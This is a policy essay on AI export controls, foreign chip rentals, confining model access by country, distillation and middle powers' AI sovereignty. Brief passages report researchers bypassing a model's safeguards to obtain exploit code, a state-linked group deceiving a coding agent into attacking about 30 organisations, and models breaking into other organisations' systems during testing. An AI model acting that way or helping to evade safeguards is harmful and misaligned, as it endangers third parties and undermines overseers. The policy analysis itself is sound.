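It's unclear whether BIS has the legal power to regulate rentals. BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to cloud computing. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that existing controls don't clearly cover rented compute, and recommends that the Senate broaden the definition of cloud services in its version of the bill.

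BIS issued its rule without waiting for the bill to become law. WilmerHale points out that BIS had apparently supported the bill because it thought it needed the extra authority, and a company challenging the rule in court could make the same point. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Its case is stronger for shipments of new chips, which are ordinary exports, than for a foreign operator changing customers for chips it already owns.

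BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already covered these rentals. If that is right, operators that relied on its older advice may have been breaking the law for three years. The National Law Review's toaster article is openly sarcastic about this claim, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier rentals contestable. BIS could weaken its position by punishing companies for something it had apparently told them was allowed, but the risk of punishment may persuade cautious operators to drop Chinese customers.

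Operators that were already renting large amounts of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Legal 500 says the rule doesn't specify what happens if an operator applies but BIS hasn't approved the licence by then. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is also unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

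### Will data centres turn Chinese customers away?

The rule depends on foreign companies giving up profitable business. An operator that ignores it may face "future export restrictions", which would hurt most if it planned to buy more American chips. Suppose an operator earns $30 million from a Chinese customer and would lose $100 million if it could no longer buy from Nvidia. It has a financial reason to comply if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that BIS will find out and act. If it already has all the chips it wants and would lose only $20 million, it has no financial reason to comply, even if punishment is certain.

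BIS has therefore threatened governments as well as companies. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict their imports, require more licences for chips or put companies on the Entity List. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said, in the week before the rule, that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures could help reveal missing chips, but they would not show who was renting the chips that were still in place.

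Nvidia had also set its own limit earlier in November, telling data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If business is measured in chips, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could still have rented 49,000 to Chinese customers, about 65 times the new threshold. Nvidia's limit could keep an operator from depending mainly on Chinese customers, but it would hardly restrict what the largest of those customers could train.

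Beijing has objected to the November rule. Chinese companies can adapt to it by applying for licences, renting smaller amounts of computing power at separate sites, turning to smugglers or using more Chinese chips. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main chip for training its next model, V5, in 2027. Other large Chinese companies would find it harder to switch to Chinese chips because they still depend on Nvidia's software for most of their training.

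If rentals supply a quarter of China's computing power and the rule stopped all of them, China would have to increase its other sources by a third to make up the loss. If BIS waited until rentals supplied a third, China would have to increase its other sources by half. BIS therefore has a reason to act before Chinese companies rent much more. But rented chips also give the United States leverage, which it loses when Chinese companies switch to smuggled or Chinese-made chips. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer in an afternoon, and Washington can press it to do so. BIS could keep some of that leverage by licensing rentals it can monitor, though each licence would also give a Chinese company more computing power.

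## Can access to a model be confined to a region?

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad still has to build or download a model. Most people and firms instead use a model that someone else runs, and they lose access if the developer stops serving them. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

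### Three routes across a border

A developer can serve a model to another country over a network. Somebody can copy the weights if the developer has published them, or steal them if not. A competitor can also collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which reproduces some of the first model's abilities without its weights. Researchers call this distillation.

| Route | Limit that could apply | Who has to apply it | Can anyone undo a mistake? |
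|---|---|---|---|
| Service over a network | Rules on who may have an account | The developer and any cloud company that resells the model | Yes, by closing the account |
| Copied weights | Export licences and protection against theft | Everyone who holds a copy | Only if nobody has passed the copy on |
| Distillation | Bans in the terms of service, caps on use, monitoring of accounts | Mostly the developer | No, the new model stays with whoever trained it |

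Export law is best suited to controlling copies of a model's weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the weights are the technology itself, much like a blueprint. But when a developer serves a model over a network, the weights never leave its servers, so a control on weights would not affect ordinary foreign users. It would mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees, including researchers it might need to fix the problem that worried the government.

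### How companies choose whom to serve

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and both lists have left out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In July 2024, OpenAI also began blocking connections from unlisted countries to its service for software developers. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said that its policy hadn't changed and that eligible customers in China could keep using the models in data centres outside China. Some customers in an unlisted country can therefore still use a model through a reseller that doesn't follow the AI company's list.

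A list of countries also depends on location, which users can disguise and companies can change by opening an office abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership test. It stopped serving companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries such as China. One reason was that such companies could use its Claude models to improve their own AI through distillation. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. No government had required the rule, and BIS did not write an ownership test into its own rule on rented chips until 14 months later.

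Companies vet customers one by one for their most dangerous models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, was also available only to vetted partners, in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations in September, with wider access to follow, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

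These releases depend mainly on whom the company trusts, so a hospital in Lyon could in principle qualify before a bank in Texas. But a government can influence whom a company trusts. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI told the US government who those partners were.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

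Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, the same day as Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Amazon researchers bypassed those safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

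The US Commerce Department learned of the report and sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Such an order is far harder to comply with than a list of countries, because a network address may show roughly where a user is but not their nationality. The table applies each rule separately.

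| User | List of countries that omits China | Anthropic's ownership rule | The June order, as Anthropic described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American visiting Shanghai | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| A French engineer at an American firm in Texas | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| A company in Singapore, 60% Chinese-owned | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| A hospital in Tokyo | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

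The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. When it tested other models, several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from China.

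Access by country determined whom the order covered, but there is only weak evidence that it caused the order. Tech Policy Press describes a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That report had a single source, and an order aimed at China would not have needed to cover Japan and France.

Anthropic's eventual fix was a new filter for every user, regardless of nationality. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

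On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (about 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). Foreign partners had to wait while Anthropic discussed wider access with officials. A government can therefore confine a model to one country fairly well if the developer serves only a hundred customers and knows each of them. This would be harder with a model like Fable 5, which had hundreds of millions of customers.

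It is unclear whether the order was legal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the Commerce Department relied partly on its power to stop exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, under provisions that name specific countries such as China and Russia. Applying them to every foreigner was unprecedented. BIS's earlier guidance had also treated using cloud software from abroad, like renting computing power, as outside export law. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government quickly backed down, which left open whether it has this power, so it could try the same thing again.

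### What a withdrawal does to countries without their own models

The June order showed other governments how little control they have over the models they use. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, examine what this means for "dependent states", their term for every country except the United States and China. They treat access to the best models as part of a country's cyber defence, because these models can find and fix software vulnerabilities as well as exploit them.

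A withdrawal of access differs from an ordinary supplier's failure. It takes effect within hours, while a government may need months to buy a replacement. Customers can't protect themselves by using a second cloud company, because the order binds the developer, so every cloud that resells the model loses it at once. The producing state can also restore access selectively. Woodward and Rogoyski think it could use this to bargain, asking for limits on cooperation with China in return for access. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted similar terms to get American chips and data centres.

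A withdrawal also doesn't disarm attackers. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, after deceiving the model into treating the work as a security test. Attackers can also download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. So a country could lose its best defensive tools while its enemies kept tools nearly as good.

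The argument is about future risk more than present harm. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a country can fix without a frontier model. They also generalise from a single episode in which most users lost one model for less than three weeks and could still use Anthropic's older ones. A longer withdrawal would matter more, especially if staff at hospitals and power companies could no longer work without the model.

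A country that threatens to withdraw a service can harm itself. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, although allied with Washington, spent billions on its own system, Galileo. In balance-of-power theory, this would be internal balancing, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect something similar in AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that countries may turn to Chinese models instead. At a G7 lunch in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned Trump that an American off switch would also damage the American companies that sell AI.

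Few countries could build a replacement for the best models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster of 100,000 chips for training frontier models needs 130 to 180. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country could much more easily afford to run an existing model on its own machines for its government and critical infrastructure. They estimate this would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the model itself would protect the country from an American order, if it could get the weights.

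### The American control on closed weights

In January 2025, BIS wrote a rule for exports of weights, as part of the framework that capped computing power by country. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* sets out which models it covered. A model's weights needed a licence if they met three conditions:

- The developer had not published them.
- Training had used at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.
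- No published model had used more operations than this one.

If C is the number of operations used to train a closed model and P is the number used for the largest published one, the rule covered the closed model when

C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ P

If someone had published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the rule would no longer have covered any closed model trained with fewer. There is little point in guarding a model if anyone can download a better one, but this condition meant that a company in China could loosen an American control by publishing a large model. A closed model trained with better methods and fewer operations could also be more dangerous than the published one and still be exempt.

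BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended American jurisdiction to weights that anyone trained abroad on chips under US export control. An Indian company that trained such a model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to its own office in Dubai, and BIS would have presumed against granting it. But a company from one of the 18 close allies could have moved its weights to most countries without a licence if it stored them securely.

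BIS also warned cloud companies that if a customer from outside those countries rented chips to train a model above the threshold, the provider should ask whether the customer would take the weights abroad. That left much of the enforcement to companies that don't normally know what their customers' files contain.

When it issued the rule, BIS believed that no existing model met the conditions. It later dropped the rule along with the country caps. The rule exempted published weights, so it would not have affected the Chinese companies that publish the leading open-weight models.

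### How far behind are open-weight models?

A country excluded from closed models can still use open-weight ones, so it falls behind only by the gap between the best open-weight and closed models. Estimates of that gap range from about three to eight months, depending on who measures it and how.

National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports two findings from evaluations of Chinese models by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which it described as about six months older. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so the gap was closer to four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average gap of about three months, using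 an index that combines many tests.

The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5. It did much worse at hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs code inside web browsers. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of success, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 vulnerabilities. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

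Woodward and Rogoyski add that the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed may be more useful to someone who wants to attack a network than a more capable closed model that refuses.

A lag of six months can matter even if the limit can't last. If a new model finds vulnerabilities that no earlier model could, countries with access can repair their software before attackers elsewhere get an equally good model. Countries without access face the same attackers but don't get this extra time.

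### Why nobody can recall a published model

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but someone with a fast connection can download them in under an hour. The copy then works without contacting Moonshot. Moonshot could take down the download page and keep its next model private, but neither step would affect a copy already in Brazil, for example. GLM-5.2's licence does little to confine that model to a region either, because Z.ai released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

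Opponents of export controls rely heavily on the claim that access to a model can't be confined to a region. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that U.S. export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. A government can't delete copies of an open-weight model in other countries, but it can forbid its own companies to use the model and punish those that do. So CEPA, an American think tank, goes too far when it claims that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open-weight model.

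It can also put pressure on whoever runs the model. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of at least 64 AI chips, and few people own a computer that large. Most users therefore reach even an open-weight model through a hosting company, which can check its customers much as Anthropic does. But hosting companies exist in many countries, so if one turns a user away, the user can try another.

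Chip controls don't prevent this either unless they are very strict. If the 64 chips are H100s, their combined TPP is about 1 million. A Chinese company could rent 11 such groups in one foreign data centre and stay below the November rule's threshold of 12 million. Serving a whole country would take far more chips, so a shortage could still limit how many people use a model and how quickly it answers.

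Access to new open-weight models is less secure than access to copies already downloaded. The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing their best models, for example if someone used one to attack China. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, and enough chips to run them, instead of relying on a hosting service. No foreign government could switch off a model stored this way, though it would gradually fall behind the most capable models.

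### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation makes it harder to keep a model's abilities at home while selling access to it abroad. The copier sends the model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Because the copier needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough chips to train it, distillation can help a company that is already close catch up more cheaply, but it can't turn a country with no AI industry into a leader.

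OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on answers copied from its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and outsiders can't easily check the evidence. No one knows how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models, which also benefited from their developers' own research.

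Collecting answers is cheap compared with building a frontier model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million tokens of output, a token being a word or part of one. If each of 16 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, they would cost

16,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $40 = $640,000

plus a smaller amount for the questions. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of training programmes for the 2026 generation of frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Higher prices would therefore do little to deter a copier, and they would drive ordinary customers away first.

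The developer has to detect the copying by looking for unusual patterns across accounts. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account, which wouldn't necessarily look unusual for a software company. Stricter limits would catch more copiers but also more honest customers. Competing developers could share what they find, since a copier can move from one company's model to another's.

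A government could order developers to check customers more carefully, but it has little power over a distilled model once it exists. Under the January 2025 rule, a model distilled from a closed American one would have been exempt from control if its developer published it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and proposes controlling access to running models as well as computing power. Using both controls would make copying harder, but it would also require honest users abroad to prove their identity to an American company, a kind of dependence that worries their governments.

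### Training one model in several countries

The country-by-country chip limits in earlier sections rely on the assumption that a large model needs one large data centre. That has been broadly true because exchanging data between distant sites is slow. Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion weights and exchange 200 gigabytes after every step. Each exchange takes 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If each step takes 10 seconds of computing, the chips work only 6 percent of the time.

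Researchers can reduce the waiting by letting each site work alone for longer. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described a method called DiLoCo. Sites in their experiments communicated 500 times less often, with little or no loss of quality. At that rate, the chips in the example would compute for 5,000 seconds between exchanges, or 97 percent of the time.

Companies already train across sites on a large scale, but mostly within one company and over fast private connections. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several of its own data centres. Training across borders has been much smaller. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on machines in five countries. It had 10 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, gives

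6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations

That is about a seventeenth of the limit in the draft treaty against superintelligence and less than a thousandth of the threshold in the American rule on model weights.

If the method works for frontier models, companies could more easily get around a cap on each country's chips without breaking it. Four countries could each keep to a limit of 50,000 H100s while one company used all 200,000 to train a single model. To catch this, the countries would have to count the computing used in each training run, wherever it took place, and each would need information from the other three. In a method like DiLoCo, every site also holds a full copy of the weights, so any of the four governments could seize a copy, and thieves could steal one from any of the four sites.

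### Whose law applies in a data centre?

A data centre is subject to the law of the country it stands in, and often to other countries' laws. Halcyon, the invented company from earlier, has its headquarters in country A, its machines in B and its users in C. A can order Halcyon to stop serving C, as the United States ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners. B can cut off the power or send in the police. If the chips are American, the United States can also set conditions on who uses them, even if it is not A, B or C.

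The United Arab Emirates has an agreement with the United States for a campus of AI data centres that would draw 5 gigawatts, a thousand times as much as Isambard-AI. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans data centres that would draw 2.2 gigawatts. Both countries will have the buildings on their soil, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that they rely on American chips and accept the American rules that come with them. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, an American cloud company may also have to hand over data it stores abroad if a US court orders it to.

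Some states have agreed to give up part of their authority over data centres on their territory. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government records in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" that Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without permission. The embassy works, but it doesn't train AI. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would extend the idea to AI and let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under foreign law. A state could use such a centre to run models under its own rules on another country's electricity. A treaty that counted chips by location would assign the centre's chips to the host, even though the host had promised not to interfere with them.

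Legal immunity also doesn't give the guest physical control. A host willing to break the agreement could still cut the power or seize the machines. Patell and Guest's idea of keeping American chips abroad as a deposit relies on the host being able to do this.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies also plan to put AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is almost constant and construction faces no local opposition. Very little is in orbit so far. Chinese organisations launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025, the first of a planned 2,800, and the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 that November. Google announced plans for two prototype satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million. Cooling, radiation and launch costs could delay or end these plans.

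A data centre in orbit would still be subject to national law, even though it would have no host country. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. States are also responsible for what their companies do in space and have to authorise and supervise it. Shipowners can often choose to register in a country with lax rules, but satellite companies have less choice because only a state involved in the launch can register the satellite. That includes a state that arranged the launch or provided the launch site, so a company could still look for a lenient state to fill one of these roles.

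If Halcyon moved its machines from B into orbit and country A registered the satellites, B would lose its power over them and A would gain it. Today that would favour the United States, which launches far more satellites than any other country. Inspectors could count the chips before launch, but would find it nearly impossible to visit them afterwards. Users would still need a radio link to the ground, and a satellite operator normally needs permission to transmit in each country it serves.

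## What can other states do to limit a foreign AI power's reach?

A country that gets its AI from abroad still controls its own market. Its government can fine a foreign company, ban a model or give public contracts to local suppliers, all without the consent of the leading AI power. It can also build its own AI or withhold something that the leading power's industry needs. Most of these measures change how people use AI inside the country but have little effect on what the leading power can build.

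### How hubs give states power over others

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, whereas many scholars had expected global trade to make states depend on one another about equally. A bank that wants to send money abroad joins SWIFT, the messaging service that most other banks already use, which makes SWIFT more useful to the next bank. Soon it is impractical for any bank to leave on its own, because a rival service is useless until many other banks join it too.

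A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that one guard could watch every inmate. The state may also be able to cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require physical or legal control of the hub and domestic institutions that let the state use that control. In 2019, they thought the United States and its allies could do both with financial messaging, as long as they agreed. The United States could also watch internet traffic, but it had no institutions for making companies cut another country off.

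AI has similar hubs. American chip rules work as a chokepoint, although Washington needs help from the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands, where other hubs are located. Cloud companies can close a customer's account, and American courts can order them to hand over data. Companies that run closed models can both monitor users and cut them off. Anthropic could detect the Chinese-linked hackers of 2025 because they were using its service, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners. Until then, the American position in AI models resembled its position on the internet in 2019. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can use it without going through a hub.

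Customers can probably leave a model more easily than a payments network, since a hospital that switches chatbots doesn't have to wait for other hospitals to switch. Nvidia's chips are harder to leave because so much AI software depends on them. Coercion also gives other states a reason to look for alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

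Farrell and Newman distinguish hub power from market power, which a state gets from having many customers foreign companies want to reach. Few countries have an AI hub, but the European Union has a market of about 450 million people.

### The price of entry to the European market

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay €1.2 billion.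 The EU can also cut a company off from its market, as KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* notes.

The Commission first used these powers on 29 August, when it sent binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that some went to unnamed developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In October, the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.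 A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information.

As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty against superintelligence. A developer above that threshold has to assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but it may keep building because the rules don't cap capability.

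The Act also exempts research, so it may not cover the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. Constantin reports in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU will be able to regulate what a company sells in Europe but not the more capable models it is still testing in California.

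Control over market access also gives states only limited leverage, because a company will obey a rule only if obeying costs less than leaving. If Halcyon, the invented company from earlier, makes €2 billion a year in the EU, it will spend €300 million on safety tests to stay. But if the EU told it to halve its training runs, and doing so would cost it €10 billion in profits worldwide, it would leave and Europeans would lose the model. Only a group of countries whose markets were together worth more than €10 billion a year to Halcyon could insist on such a limit.

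Washington can also retaliate against enforcement. After the European Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, which is separate from the AI Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". CSIS's *Why Greenland Could Spur Europe's Digital Awakening* reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick has linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in EU digital rules, and that the State Department sanctioned Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a campaigner who expected the first three to six months of AI Act enforcement to set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission was still asking Anthropic and OpenAI questions.

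### Bans, data rules, purchasing and competition law

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The company had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights of its models. The order limited the use of one service in Italy but didn't reduce DeepSeek's capability.

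The United States has considered a similar step as a user of Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July 2026 that it might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, and a protest letter from the Little Tech Association on behalf of 179 founders and companies. The association accepted that governments might need stricter rules for models that a company in a hostile country controls or operates, but wanted Americans to remain free to run published weights on their own machines. That distinction is sensible if the danger is data leaking abroad, but it doesn't protect against hidden behaviour in the weights themselves.

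Other governments require data to stay in the country. In 2018, India's central bank told payment companies to store data on Indian payments only in India. In 2021, it barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for almost a year because the company hadn't complied. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a foreign government to watch what people ask a model, but that government could still have the model switched off. The protection is also weaker if an American company runs the local data centre. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee US authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent.

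Public purchasing can affect capability in the long run by giving domestic suppliers money to improve. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. This takes sales from Nvidia and helps Huawei build a substitute, so it could eventually narrow the American lead. Smaller countries have much less to spend. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that a leading model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion to train by late 2027. A government that spent $100 million a year on AI would need 10 to 30 years to pay for one.

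Competition law deals with dominant companies, but usually one market at a time. Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* describes cases that the European Commission opened against Meta and Google in December 2025. Meta had barred companies that mainly sell general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's service for businesses, while keeping its own assistant in the app. The Commission thinks Google may have trained its models on YouTube videos while forbidding competitors to do the same.

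A ruling against Meta would give Europeans more assistants to choose from. But many of the companies that would benefit, such as OpenAI, are also American, so Europe could get a more competitive market while remaining just as dependent on the United States. Akimitsu points out that competition authorities can't reach the most concentrated layers of the supply chain, such as mineral refining, because they are under foreign or state control.

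### National programmes beside the leaders' spending

A country can also try to build its own alternative, which balance-of-power theorists call internal balancing. Woodward and Rogoyski collect figures for the largest programmes.

| Who pays | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors in American AI | $286 billion | 2025 alone |
| Investors in Anthropic | $65 billion | One funding round in May 2026 |
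| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion | Reported investment at home and abroad since early 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN) | Over $100 billion | Planned |
| European Union (InvestAI) | €200 billion | Target |

The amounts aren't fully comparable, since some are only plans and some Emirati money goes to projects abroad. Even so, the Emirates' total for more than two years is about half of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. The EU wants to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 that SpaceXAI already has in its Colossus 2 data centre. The EU would also have to import the chips, and European industry pays about twice as much as American industry for the electricity to run them.

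Many of these programmes rely on the country they are supposed to provide independence from. In an index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, about 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Brause and Mulani, in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, compare 12 countries and blocs and class only the United States and China as fully sovereign. They consider South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partly sovereign, and Israel, Singapore and Australia largely dependent.

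Building a model as good as last year's best is much easier than building one that leads today. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, in two years a country could match today's best model with an eighth of the compute. Many governments don't need to train a model from scratch, because they can adapt an open-weight model to their own language for a few million dollars. India, for instance, supports Sarvam, whose models work in Indian languages and serve schools and health care.

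Segal notes that middle powers hope spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. This seems reasonable for schools and hospitals, which can benefit from an older model. It is riskier for cyber defence, where attackers may have a newer model.

### Pooling, aligning and hedging

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two leaders, pooling resources with similar countries, or hedging by using several suppliers. The Tony Blair Institute prefers specialising to building everything. Its *Technological Chokepoints* argues that self-sufficiency might make a country more resilient but would limit its chances of gaining influence over others.

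Pooling resources among states is still mostly an idea. ORF America's *Beyond ASML* proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India cooperate on chips. The combination makes some sense, because South Korea makes memory chips, Japan makes chipmaking equipment, and the Emirates have money and energy. But the four countries would still need ASML's machines for the most advanced chips, and all have close ties to Washington that they may not want to endanger.

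More middle powers have joined an American project. Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership that Washington convened, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June 2026, the same month in which the American order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's newest models. France had at first opposed joining. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that countries without a framework of their own still align with Washington by default, despite growing doubts about whether they can trust Washington. The partnership can help its members resist Chinese pressure on minerals but gives them little protection against American pressure.

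States can deal with both the United States and China, though doing so can require concessions. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* cites Canada's agreement with Beijing as a sign that countries want room to manoeuvre. Canada lowered tariffs on Chinese electric cars and got better access to the Chinese market for its farm products. AI is more sensitive than cars, however, and the Emirates had to limit their cooperation with China to get American chips.

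Chinese open-weight models are a cheaper hedge, but their availability depends on Washington as well as Beijing, because the US could restrict which foreign models American firms and allies may use. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the US could then control both a country's main supplier and its fallback. American companies disagree about such restrictions. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta publicly defended open-weight models as tools for cyber defence, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case in Washington.

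### Why the Netherlands and Taiwan haven't squeezed the leader

No company can make the most advanced chips without ASML's lithography machines. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge describes them as a potential weapon that could cut any country off from advanced AI chips. In January 2026, during a dispute over Greenland, the Dutch think tank DenkWerk urged Europe to restrict ASML's exports to pressure the United States, according to NL Times' *Block U.S. from EU markets, restrict ASML exports, Dutch think tank urges*.

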